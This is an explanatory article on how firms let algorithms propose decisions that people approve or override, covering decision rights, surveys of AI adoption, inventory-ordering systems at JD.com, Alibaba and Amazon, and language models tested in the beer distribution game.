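# Firms steered by algorithms: machine proposals and human approval in investment, operations and supply chains

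## What does it mean for algorithms to steer a firm's decisions?

Many firms use software to work out what to order, what to charge or which trades to make, and have a person accept or reject the result. An algorithm here is any computational procedure that turns data into a recommended action, from a textbook inventory formula to a model trained on millions of past sales. It steers a decision to the extent that a different algorithm would have led the firm to act differently, regardless of who reviewed the recommendation.

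### One purchase order

In an invented but ordinary example, a supermarket chain's warehouse orders olive oil once a week from a supplier who takes two weeks to deliver. Overnight, the software reads the sales records, the stock count and the list of deliveries already on their way. From past sales it forecasts demand of 400 cases a week. Today's order, together with the stock already held or on its way, has to last three weeks, until next week's order arrives. Expected demand over those three weeks is 1,200 cases. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 80 cases a week, or about 139 over three weeks if the weekly errors are independent (80 × √3). The chain wants a 95% chance of not running out. If the errors are normally distributed, that requires 1.645 standard deviations of spare stock, or 228 cases, which brings the target to 1,428. The warehouse holds 500 cases and another 400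 are on the way, which leaves 528 to order, or exactly eleven pallets of 48.

That figure is a *proposal*, an action that an algorithm works out and puts forward. It appears on a purchasing manager's screen beside a button. If she clicks the button, that is *approval*, a person's decision to let a proposal take effect. If she types in another number or deletes the line, that is an *override*. Suppose she raises the order to thirteen pallets because she knows that a rival shop next to the chain's largest store closes on Friday. The closure is *private information*, a relevant fact that a person knows but that is missing from the algorithm's data.

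She makes a real but narrow decision. Somebody at head office chose the 95%, perhaps years ago. At 99%, the same data would have given an order of 622 cases, which rounds up to thirteen pallets. So a setting she may never have seen affects the order as much as her knowledge of the neighbourhood does. The supplier, the weekly schedule and the forecasting method were also settled before she logged in.

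### The parts of a decision

It helps to split a decision into seven parts: setting the goal, gathering facts, generating options, choosing among them, approving the choice, executing it and reviewing the result. In the olive oil case, head office set the goal. The software gathered the facts and chose a quantity, but it hardly generated options, since the formula leads straight to one number. The manager approved the quantity, the software sent the order, and quite possibly nobody reviewed the result.

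Older lists of the steps in a decision are shorter. Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organisations, used four phases: intelligence, design, choice and review (Pomerol and Adam, 2008, *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*). By intelligence he meant finding out what is going on and whether it calls for a decision. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separate acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and allow a different level of automation within each (summarised in Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*). Neither list includes approval, which hardly needed its own entry when one person both chose and approved.

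The split helps avoid a common confusion, because "software runs our inventory" can mean that software gathers the facts or that it does everything except set the goal. Zheng and colleagues add that authority applies to particular actions. One participant may be allowed to propose, another to approve and a third to stop the work, while a critic who finds a fault may have no power to stop it. Their paper is about science teams, but firms make the same distinctions in their *decision rights*, the rules on who may make, change or veto which decision.

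### Four arrangements

Firms combine these parts in four main ways, which differ most plainly in what happens when nobody does anything.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Nothing happens | Ask for a proposal when they want one, then make the decision |
| Proposal that needs approval | The proposal waits | Approve or override each proposal |
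| Management by exception | The proposal takes effect | Look only at flagged cases |
| Full automation within limits | The proposal takes effect | Set the limits and watch overall results |

The big step is from case-by-case approval to *management by exception*, because orders the manager doesn't review then go out instead of being held. Influence also passes from the manager to whoever writes the rule for flagging orders. If the system flags only orders that differ from last week's by more than 30%, and last week's was ten pallets, the eleven-pallet order goes out without the manager applying what she knows about the rival shop. A single firm will usually run several arrangements at once, such as full automation for table salt and approval for Christmas stock.

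Two easily confused measures describe how far algorithms steer a firm's decisions. *Adherence* is the share of a model's proposals that people carry out unchanged. The *automation rate* is the share of all the firm's decisions of one kind that a model produces and the firm executes without human change. Suppose a buyer receives 100 proposed orders and overrides five, while a colleague places another 100 orders of the same kind by hand. Adherence is 95%, but the automation rate is 47.5%, because only 95 of the 200 orders came from the model and were executed unchanged.

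High adherence is hard to interpret because the buyer may have checked every line and agreed, or checked none. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, raises adherence. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, lowers it. To tell whether people are doing their job, we need to know which proposals were good as well as what percentage they accepted.

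### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a person with a veto may not be in charge. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Their examples involve only people. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

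Superiors rubber-stamp proposals because they lack information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows little about the alternatives, she may well pick something worse. Her best course is therefore to accept the proposal, provided that their aims do not conflict too much. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance, and telling people to be more careful will not stop it. Overload and urgency make it worse. A manager with 300 order lines to approve in three hours has 36 seconds for each, which is enough time to compare a quantity with last week's but far too little to rebuild a forecast.

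Aghion and Tirole's theory applies only partly to algorithms. They model a subordinate with private interests, such as a career, who works harder at finding good projects when the boss is less likely to overrule him. An ordering algorithm has no career and does not work less hard after an override, so this reason for delegating does not apply. But the software's objective can still differ from the firm's. If it leaves out spoilage, for example, the software will propose orders that are too large week after week, and an approver who cannot see the omission will pass them.

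Whoever selects the evidence and alternatives that reach the screen can also shape a decision, even without the right to approve it, as Zheng and colleagues point out. They argue that approval has substance only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override or escalate. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, even if the proposal comes with an explanation or a confidence score. Their argument is conceptual and relies on other researchers' experiments, but it works well as a checklist. The olive oil manager can override the proposal, but if her screen shows only "528" and a button, she cannot inspect the evidence and objections or ask for further checks.

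Machine outputs can also acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. For example, a firm that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval makes it easier to agree with the machine, without changing anyone's formal rights.

The veto still has some value. Real authority can shift from one order line to the next, and on the one line where the manager knew about the rival shop, she was better informed than the algorithm and used her authority to some effect.

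### A short history

People have expected computers to take over management for nearly as long as businesses have used them. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, summarise it as a forecast of the demise of middle management. According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, Leavitt, Whisler and later writers reasoned that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of the firm and its operations. Once computers carried it, top managers could bypass the middle and take more decisions themselves. Most of the remaining middle managers would move down into routine work and a few would move up, leaving the firm shaped like an hourglass.

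Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) introduced terms that help in discussing which decisions a machine could take. It separated programmed decisions, which recur and follow a definite procedure, from non-programmed ones, which are novel and ill-structured. A practical test is whether one could teach the decision to a successor. LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*, a management textbook chapter, notes that the rules and criteria of a programmed decision can be laid out clearly for somebody new, and a firm can often hand a decision like that to a computer. But RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had already argued that, as the technical problems were solved, the choice between person and computer would depend more on economic and other consequences.

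Leavitt returned to the forecast in 1966 with Klahr, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. By then, computers had replaced people at routine arithmetic, and since about 1955 operations research had partly or wholly programmed some inventory control and production scheduling. Top managers' jobs had barely changed, and middle line managers "have not been swept away". The paper also places tasks on a scale that is still useful. Preparing a payroll has fixed steps and can be almost entirely programmed. Scheduling a factory produces a plan and takes more coordination. Deciding whether to expand a plant has no settled procedure. Tasks move along this scale as people at the top of the firm take a vague new problem, define it, and pass it down in a more routine form. On this account, more tasks are programmed over time because managers keep turning judgement into procedure.

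By 1993, the evidence was mixed on whether computers reduced or increased the number of middle managers. Among the studies that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed, interviews in 19 insurance companies found that computers had reduced the number of management levels, while at a shoe manufacturer clerical staff fell by 17% and managerial staff rose by more than 22%. Only one of the seven studies that pointed to a decline defined "middle management". Pinsonneault and Kraemer proposed that the outcome depends on who holds the decision rights. Top managers used the technology to cut middle management where they controlled both computing and the organisation's other decisions, while middle managers used it to add to their own number where control was dispersed. This explanation had only preliminary support from a single case study, but it fits the mixed evidence better than any claim that computers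 push firms in one direction.

Meanwhile, algorithms took over many kinds of programmed decisions. Lenders began scoring loan applicants with formulas fitted to past repayments. A common set-up accepts applicants above one score, declines those below another and sends the rest to a loan officer, which is management by exception. After the United States deregulated air fares in 1978, airlines built revenue management systems, which work out how many seats to hold back for travellers who book late and pay more. Retailers connected their tills to their ordering systems to automate replenishment, as in the olive oil order. In algorithmic trading, software can send orders to an exchange within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one, so people set limits on positions and losses and can stop the program. In all these cases, the firm makes the same kind of decision many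 times, and somebody has reduced the goal to a number.

Since 2025, *AI agents*, systems built on a language model that plan and carry out several steps with software tools, have begun to take on work that has no fixed procedure. Some still require human approval, but at a new point in the process. Zheng and colleagues describe a research system called AutoResearchClaw, in which AI agents can move between stages on their own and a human researcher decides at designated checkpoints whether the work proceeds. A purchasing agent of the same design might find suppliers, compare their terms, draft a contract and then stop for a signature. The signature would approve many choices at once, most of which the signer would not have seen as choices.

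### Human approval as an "early stage"

Calling human approval an early stage implies that firms in which people approve machine proposals come first, and firms in which AI also sets goals and authorises action come later. This is a hypothesis, and either change could happen without the other. Trading firms long ago stopped having people approve individual orders, but they still decide what their algorithms are for. Conversely, a board could keep signing every strategy while a model in effect writes them all.

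The usual argument for the hypothesis is that competition will favour firms that drop the human step. The fate of the 1958 forecast is only moderate evidence against it. Leavitt and Whisler wrote about machines that could do little beyond programmed work, and Klahr and Leavitt expected programs that made good but fallible guesses to spread within a few years and eventually reach upper management. They were badly wrong about the timing, which gives more reason to distrust predicted dates than to rule out a shift in that direction.

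Rising adherence would not settle whether algorithms steer a firm's decisions, since people may agree more often because the proposals have improved. Changes in decision rights would be better evidence, such as a firm reviewing only the exceptions in a class of orders that once all needed approval, or widening the limits within which its software acts. Goal-setting is harder to observe. Suppose the supermarket's software began to reset the 95% target without anyone's approval. If it raised the target to 99% because that earned more profit, it would still be serving a higher-level goal that a person had set, even though it would appear to have taken over goal-setting.

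## How much decision-making have firms handed over so far?

The large surveys of AI in business ask whether a firm uses AI or some kind of management software, not how many decisions it has handed over. The share of respondents who say yes ranges from about 18% to 90%, depending on the country, who is asked and how the question is worded. Far fewer say yes to questions that come closer to asking whether the firm has handed over decisions. The most plausible reading is that firms have handed many narrow, repetitive decisions to older software and relatively few to language models, but none of these surveys measures that directly.

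### How many firms use AI

The broadest American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks to part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses. Since November 2025, the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". About 18% of firms said yes at the end of 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). The share moved between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

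Earlier rounds asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so the old and new series are not comparable. Allen's growth figures imply a rate of just under 10% in September 2025 on the old wording, which would mean that AI use almost doubled in a few months. Much of that jump must come from the change in wording. Reported use among manufacturers rose by 159% from the old series to the new one, and no obvious change in factories that autumn explains the increase.

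About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so a count of firms mostly reflects very small ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that, in data up to 9 August 2026, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms reported using AI, against more than a third of the largest. The Census Bureau also added a longer set of AI questions over the winter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses to them, from roughly 10% of the businesses contacted. In the paper's working version, the rate of AI use rises from 18% to 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

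Surveys of executives give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives picked the technologies their firm was using from a list that ranged from text generation to robotics. On average 69% of firms used at least one, and in the United States 78% did. Allen attributes much of the gap with the Census figure to the samples, since firms with 250 or more employees make up 27% of the American executive sample but only 0.9% of US firms. Executives may also feel some pressure to report using AI. The British executives had answered the same question in early 2025, and the share using AI has since risen from 61% to 71%, which is better evidence of growth than the jump in the Census series.

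The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 89% reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. These figures suggest light use but don't rule out delegation, since a stock-ordering system can place thousands of orders without taking any of the chief executive's time.

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June, asking to what extent their organisations were using AI agents in each business function. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said theirs was scaling agents (rolling them out beyond pilot projects) in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's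 earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as the year before.

The highest figures are for *algorithmic management*, software that fully or partly automates tasks that human managers used to do. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey covered 15 uses of such software, from drawing up work schedules to sanctioning poor performance. According to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD brief on the results, 90% of firms in the United States had at least one of these uses, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition is very broad and includes software without AI, and even software that collects data about workers without processing them, so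 an electronic time clock could qualify.

### Using AI without handing anything over

A firm can answer yes to most of these questions without having handed over any decisions. In the Census data, 66% of the firms that use AI said that it only helped people with their work, without replacing tasks or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the pollster Ipsos, which asked workers at small American businesses what they mainly used AI for. Of those who used it, 64% named personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and 6% said that they automated workflows with minimal human involvement. About half of the workers used AI, so that 6% is about 3% of all workers at these businesses.

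| Source | What the respondent reports | Share | A yes that hands over no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | The business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 17–20% of US firms | A clerk drafts a job advert with a chatbot |
| Yotzov and colleagues | The firm uses at least one listed AI technology | 69% of firms in four countries | A designer generates pictures for a brochure |
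| OECD | The firm provides at least one of 15 management tools | 79% in four European countries | A system records working hours |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | The organisation is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% at large organisations | An agent drafts contracts that a lawyer rewrites and signs |
| MH&L News | The worker mainly uses AI to automate workflows with minimal human involvement | 6% of AI users at small businesses | Software files invoices by date |

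The answer "it only augments our work" does not show how much decision-making a firm has handed over. A buyer who accepts every proposed order may sincerely say that the software helps her, although it has most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. She is reporting how the work feels, and perhaps who clicks the button. To measure the software's influence, a survey would have to ask how often she changes the proposed order.

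McKinsey asked whether organisations had determined how and when a model's output needs human validation, and the respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were more likely to say yes. But a firm could say yes whether a person checks every output or one in a thousand. Many small firms may have no rule at all. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses, who are not a representative sample. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Without such a policy, an employee can hand a decision to a chatbot even though no one has changed who is authorised to make it.

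The OECD figures have the same gap, because "fully or partially" covers both software that suggests a rota and software that imposes one. The breakdown by type of tool is more informative. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% used software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance. Firms seem more hesitant where the outcome matters more to the worker, though the OECD points out that regulation or staff attitudes could also explain the pattern. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that one in four workplaces make decisions affecting staff in this way, and also cites the OECD's finding that eight in ten firms use some automated tool. The two figures come from different questions, so the difference between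 them is only suggestive. A European Commission paper, *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, distinguishes degrees of automation and argues that fully automating management is impossible in regular workplaces, a claim that yes-or-no questions about tools cannot test.

### Counting decisions instead

Two hypothetical firms show how widely AI adoption and the delegation of decisions can differ. At an advertising agency, 200 people use a chatbot every day for emails and slides, but people make all the decisions. A wholesaler has used a reordering system since 2005. Each week, the system proposes 9,500 of the firm's 10,000 order lines, and buyers write the other 500. The buyers change 500 of the proposals and send the remaining 9,000 unchanged. When the Census Bureau asks whether they use AI, the agency says yes and the wholesaler's owner, who has never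 thought of the reordering system as AI, says no. Yet the agency's automation rate is zero, while the wholesaler's is 90% (9,000 of 10,000 lines), with adherence of about 95% (9,000 of 9,500 proposals).

These two rates are better measures of delegation because they count what happened to each decision, but they ignore how much money each line involved. If the 1,000 lines that buyers wrote or changed made up 60% of spending, the software settled only 40% of it. Neither rate shows whether anybody checked a line, so a firm that wanted to describe its delegation properly would also publish the share of decisions that nobody reviewed, separately for each kind of decision.

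Firms seldom publish such figures, although the Chinese retailer JD.com uses an automation rate, which the next section discusses, and some AI companies give figures for their own research. The reasons the rest don't are partly guesswork. One obstacle is that a firm cannot calculate either rate if its system saves the final order but discards the original proposal. Another is that somebody has to decide whether a weekly order for 300 products is one decision or 300. When a buyer changes a single line in that order, adherence is 0% if the order counts as one decision and 99.7% if it counts as 300.

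The number can also embarrass a firm whether it is high or low. Low adherence suggests that the firm wasted money on the software. Adherence close to 100% may lead people to ask what the approvers are for, which is awkward for a firm that has assured customers or a regulator that a person makes the decision. A retailer that reveals which orders go out unchecked also gives its suppliers information they could use to their advantage.

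### Old automation and new agents

Among the firms in the Census data that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Bonney and colleagues report that firms are least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. This is surprising because inventory control was among the first things firms programmed, but many respondents probably reserve the word "AI" for newer tools. The old Census question gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, but not reorder formulas. Many of the small firms that dominate the sample may also have no warehouse to run. The low figure for sourcing is therefore very weak evidence of how many orders software decides.

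The figure for strategy, by contrast, makes firms seem to have handed over more decision-making than they have. It is 45% of the 18% of firms that use AI, or about 8% of all firms. A firm could be counted because a manager asked a chatbot to summarise a competitor's annual report, so the figure doesn't show that a model chose the strategy.

Agents are still uncommon in any single function. Across all of McKinsey's respondents, 12% reported scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management (organising and finding what the firm knows), 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The 40% for large organisations is higher because it counts those scaling agents in at least one function. Manufacturing ranks last for agents, but it is one of the three functions, with supply chain management and service operations, in which AI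 users most often reported lower costs. Older forms of machine learning may be producing those savings, but the survey does not separate their effects from those of agents.

It therefore makes sense to estimate delegation to older software and to language-model agents separately. Firms can delegate very heavily to older software in stock replenishment, electronic trading and consumer credit, but the adoption surveys give no automation rate for any of the three. Language-model agents can take on a much wider range of work, and the limited evidence on their use suggests that people use them for assistance far more often than for unsupervised action.

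### What the forecasts are worth

Firms have been fairly good at predicting whether they will use AI. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms in the Census survey planned to use it within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. By the winter, 18% were using it, and firms' plans implied a rise to about 22% within six months.

Predictions of what AI will do to the firm have been less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in the 2026 survey only 14% reported that it had. In 2026, 39% expected a decline over the next year. If expectations overshoot by the same proportion again, about 17% will see one. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single year's results, but it is a better starting point than the 39% itself.

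McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, and its report partly promotes that service. It recommends the practices of "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and describe its impact as significant. Above all, it recommends redesigning whole workflows around AI. The group consists of 92 respondents describing their own organisations. Redesigning workflows may have increased their earnings, or well-run firms may be better at both redesigning workflows and making money.

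## How do algorithms run a supply chain?

Replenishment, deciding how much stock to reorder, is a good example of how an algorithm reaches a proposal, because the core of the calculation is two short formulas. Large retailers now add neural networks, but the network Alibaba uses for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse still has one of the two formulas built in.

### One order, step by step

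The olive oil order was based on a 95% chance of not running out, a figure somebody at head office had chosen. A firm can instead derive the percentage from its costs. Suppose weekly demand for a product is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30. Each unit of demand the shop can't meet costs it 4, mostly in lost profit. Each unit left over costs it 1, for storage, spoilage and tied-up money.

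Imagine stocking up for a single week, one unit at a time. The 101st unit has about a 50% chance of finding a buyer, so stocking it avoids an expected shortage cost of 2 and adds an expected leftover cost of 0.5. The 150th unit has only about a 5% chance, so it avoids 0.2 and adds 0.95. The shop should keep adding units until the two amounts are equal. At that point, the probability that the stock covers demand is

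shortage cost / (shortage cost + leftover cost) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

This ratio is the *critical fractile*. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability below the mean plus 0.84 standard deviations, so the target for one week is 100 + 0.84 × 30, or about 125 units. The formula can also show what costs a chosen percentage implies. The 95% for olive oil makes sense only if a missing case costs 19 times as much as a leftover one, and whoever chose it may never have considered that ratio.

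Now suppose that the stock must cover three weeks, because deliveries take time. Mean demand is 300, the standard deviation is 30 × √3, or about 52, and the target rises to about 344. The *base-stock rule* turns this target into an order:

order = target − (stock on hand + stock in transit), or zero if that is negative.

With 250 units on hand or in transit, the system proposes ordering 94 more. If it didn't count the units in transit, it would order the same goods again every week until the first delivery arrived.

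Suppose the marketing department has planned a discount that will double demand in one of the three weeks, but nobody has entered it in the data. The discount raises expected demand over the three weeks to 400. Even if it adds no uncertainty, the target should be 444 and the order 194, but the system still proposes 94. With that order, the chance of running short rises from 20% to about 86%, and the expected shortage from about 6 units to about 60. An approver who checked the arithmetic would find no error. A wrong cost estimate does less damage in this example. If a missing unit really cost 9 instead of 4, the fractile would be 0.9 and the right order 117.

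The mistake can also carry over into later forecasts. If customers want 400 units and the shop has 344, its records show sales of 344. Software that treats sales as demand will then underestimate demand for the next promotion too. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon's researchers corrected for this. An online shop can count visits to a product's page while the product is out of stock, then estimate demand using the share of visits that led to a purchase in other weeks.

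Unrecorded demand also makes the shortage cost hard to measure. According to *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba therefore trains and judges its ordering system on two other quantities: the share of days that end with a product out of stock, and turnover time, which is roughly how many days a unit sits in the warehouse. In one round of training, cutting out-of-stock days by one percentage point counted about as much as cutting turnover time by two days. Somebody has to choose that weighting, and it affects every order the system proposes.

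### Three ways to build the system

The calculation above is an example of *forecast-then-optimise*. One program predicts demand and another turns the prediction into an order. People have to supply the costs and keep the data complete, but they can build and repair the two programs separately. A planner who notices that the promotion is missing can correct the forecast without changing anything else.

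The drawback is that an accurate forecast can still lead to a poor order. Engineers often train the forecasting program to minimise its average error, which counts 50 units too many the same as 50 too few. With the costs above, 50 too few is four times as expensive. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), researchers at JD.com and two universities, add in *ORPR* that the optimisation step can amplify small forecasting errors. The base-stock rule also works best when customers wait for a product that has run out, but Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to wait.

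*End-to-end deep learning* uses a single neural network to turn sales histories, product details and the calendar into an order. The network learns from examples of good orders, which engineers can compute from old data because it is much easier to work out what a firm should have ordered once demand is known. But people still have to decide what counts as a good order. The network may also pick up accidental patterns in past sales and do badly on unusual products. If it produces no separate forecast, a planner who knows about a promotion can only correct the order itself.

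*Reinforcement learning* can learn without examples of good orders. The program tries out orders in a simulated warehouse, receives a score, and shifts towards the kinds that scored well. This lets it take account of how today's order affects next month's stock. People have to supply a realistic simulator and a scoring rule, and do a lot of tuning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites earlier research in which reinforcement learning with large neural networks matched good rules of thumb on some classic inventory problems, but only after extensive tuning. At Alibaba, the first version of the reinforcement learning system needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of algorithm scientists, whereas engineers with one or two scientists could maintain the forecast-then-optimise system.

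Alibaba's newer version needs only one model for all products, largely because its designers built the base-stock rule into it. The network outputs a target stock level, and the program subtracts the stock on hand and in transit to set the order. The designers also made the network build its target from measures of past and forecast demand, so that products that sell more tend to get higher targets. In principle the network could learn to undo both restrictions, but they make obvious mistakes less likely during training. In a test on 5,000 past product histories, the share of days out of stock was 10 percentage points higher without the restrictions, and stock turned over about six days more slowly. A single training run on this scale took about 24 hours, so a method that needs fewer attempts saves a lot of time.

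JD.com's newer system combines all three approaches. Its network first learns to forecast sales, then to imitate reference orders from an optimisation model, and finally improves through reinforcement learning. The researchers adjusted the optimisation model's setting for acceptable lost sales until the simulated turnover matched what the business had achieved. By imitating that model's orders, the network learns the compromise between running out of stock and holding too much that JD.com's managers had reached in practice and may never have written down.

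The system also had trouble with promotions. In a simulation based on a major sales event, it stocked too little because most of its training data came from ordinary weeks. It cut total costs by 9.9% compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, and by 11.2% after further training on a small set of experts' ordering decisions. The extra gain is small and comes from a single case, but it shows that people can add their knowledge to the system before it makes a proposal, instead of overriding the proposal afterwards.

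### The field test at JD.com

In September 2025, JD.com let the new system order 331 snack products for 30 days. Because the firm stocks each product in several warehouses, the test covered 3,899 product-warehouse pairs. Compared with similar products that stayed on the existing algorithm, holding costs were about 30% lower, turnover time was 5.27 days shorter and the in-stock rate was 2.29% higher. Retailers normally need more stock to keep products available more often, so an improvement in all three would be impressive.

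However, JD.com's managers chose which products got the new system, and they favoured those with high automation rates, meaning that buyers rarely change the orders. This was sensible because frequent changes would have made the test partly a measure of the buyers. But buyers probably leave a product alone because its demand is steady and its suppliers are reliable, and such a product might do well under any algorithm.

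Zhao and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching each treated product with an untreated one that had similar turnover and demand, but they did not match on the automation rate. If buyers intervened more often in the comparison group, the results reflect both the difference between the algorithms and the difference in human intervention, and the published figures cannot separate the two effects.

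A second comparison in the paper suggests that the groups differed from the start. Its baseline is September 2024, when both groups used the old algorithm. Over the following year, holding costs rose by 3.7% for the treated products and by 22.05% for the others. Turnover improved by 4.07 days more in the treated group, and the in-stock rate by only 0.47% more. If both comparisons use the same products, the treated group already had about 18% lower holding costs and most of its in-stock advantage before the new system placed any orders.

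The year-on-year figures are therefore the better guide. They imply that the new system lowered holding costs by about 15%, half the headline figure, and made little difference to how often products were in stock. Even 15% may be too high, because simulations on snack foods before the test showed a saving of only 7%. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for the field results, which cover a single month.

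Even a correct estimate would apply mainly to products where buyers rarely intervene. The test offers little evidence on products where they intervene often, which is where a human approver is most likely to know something useful. A later section covers whether buyers' changes usually help.

### Alibaba and Amazon

Amazon's test is older than JD.com's but much better designed. Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products either to a reinforcement learning system or to the firm's existing system, which used a more classical formula, and ran both for 26 weeks. Because assignment was random, the two groups of products should differ only by chance. Stock levels were 12% lower under the new system, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue.

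In the same paper, almost two-thirds of the new system's improvement over the classical formula was available without reinforcement learning. The researchers used 19 weeks of past data to compare several methods with an imaginary planner who knows the future. The classical formula earned 65% of what that planner would have earned, and the new system earned 79%. The classical formula with a simple correction for delivery times reached 74%. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) later combined the same training method with known properties of the best ordering policies. Alibaba's researchers had the same idea when they built in the base-stock rule.

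Alibaba's system has the widest coverage. By October 2025 it handled every product that the company itself sells on Tmall, its online marketplace for brands, which amounts to over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses. Xie and colleagues call this a 100% deployment, meaning that the system works out orders for all of these products. They don't report how many orders people change, so the figure doesn't show how much of the ordering is automated.

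The paper reports three results from the field. In July 2024 Alibaba tried the system on a tenth of its imported products and found that turnover time fell by 9.53 days more than for the rest, while out-of-stock days also fell slightly. But it had picked products with serious stock problems, which might have improved anyway. In April 2025 it extended the system to all imported and 87% of domestic products, and simulated what the old algorithms would have done in the same month. Turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones than in the simulation, with no distinguishable difference in how often they ran out. In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter than a year earlier, but many other things may have changed in that year.

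The April figures are the most useful of the three because they cover nearly the whole range and compare the two systems under the same conditions, though only in a simulation. Alibaba estimates that the improvement freed 350 million yuan of stock, assuming it holds 5 billion on average. This saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital, which is not much for a company of Alibaba's size and has to cover the engineers and computers the system needs.

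A firm with a million orders to place cannot have people study each one, but people may still approve the policy that produces them. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes how Amazon tests a new supply-chain policy in an experiment, after which people decide whether to launch it or roll it back. They have to wait weeks to see the effect on revenue, because suppliers must first deliver the goods and customers must buy them. They may also disagree about whether to launch a policy that raises revenue but ties up more money. A decision to launch is still human approval, but it covers all the orders that follow, including those that someone in a local warehouse would have decided better.

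### Language models in the beer game

Each of these systems is a numerical model built for one task. A general-purpose language model can also place orders from a written description of the situation. Researchers have tested this in the beer distribution game, which business schools have used since the 1960s to teach how supply chains go wrong.

In the beer game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player orders from the next one up the chain, and shipments typically take two weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players cannot talk to one another. They pay for stock they hold and for orders they cannot yet fill, and they try to keep the chain's total cost low. Typically, a small rise in customer demand causes a shortage, players order too much, and the swings in orders get larger towards the factory, which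 is called the *bullwhip effect*. One common cause is that players forget about the beer already on its way to them, which the base-stock rule subtracts.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put language models in all four roles and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had roughly double the students' costs. Costs were 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model. The best set-up, with a spending limit and better-chosen information, had costs 80% lower.

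These are averages, and the same model's results could vary widely from one game to the next, even with identical customer demand and instructions.

| Model in all four roles | Average cost over 30 games | Cost of the worst game | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
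| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

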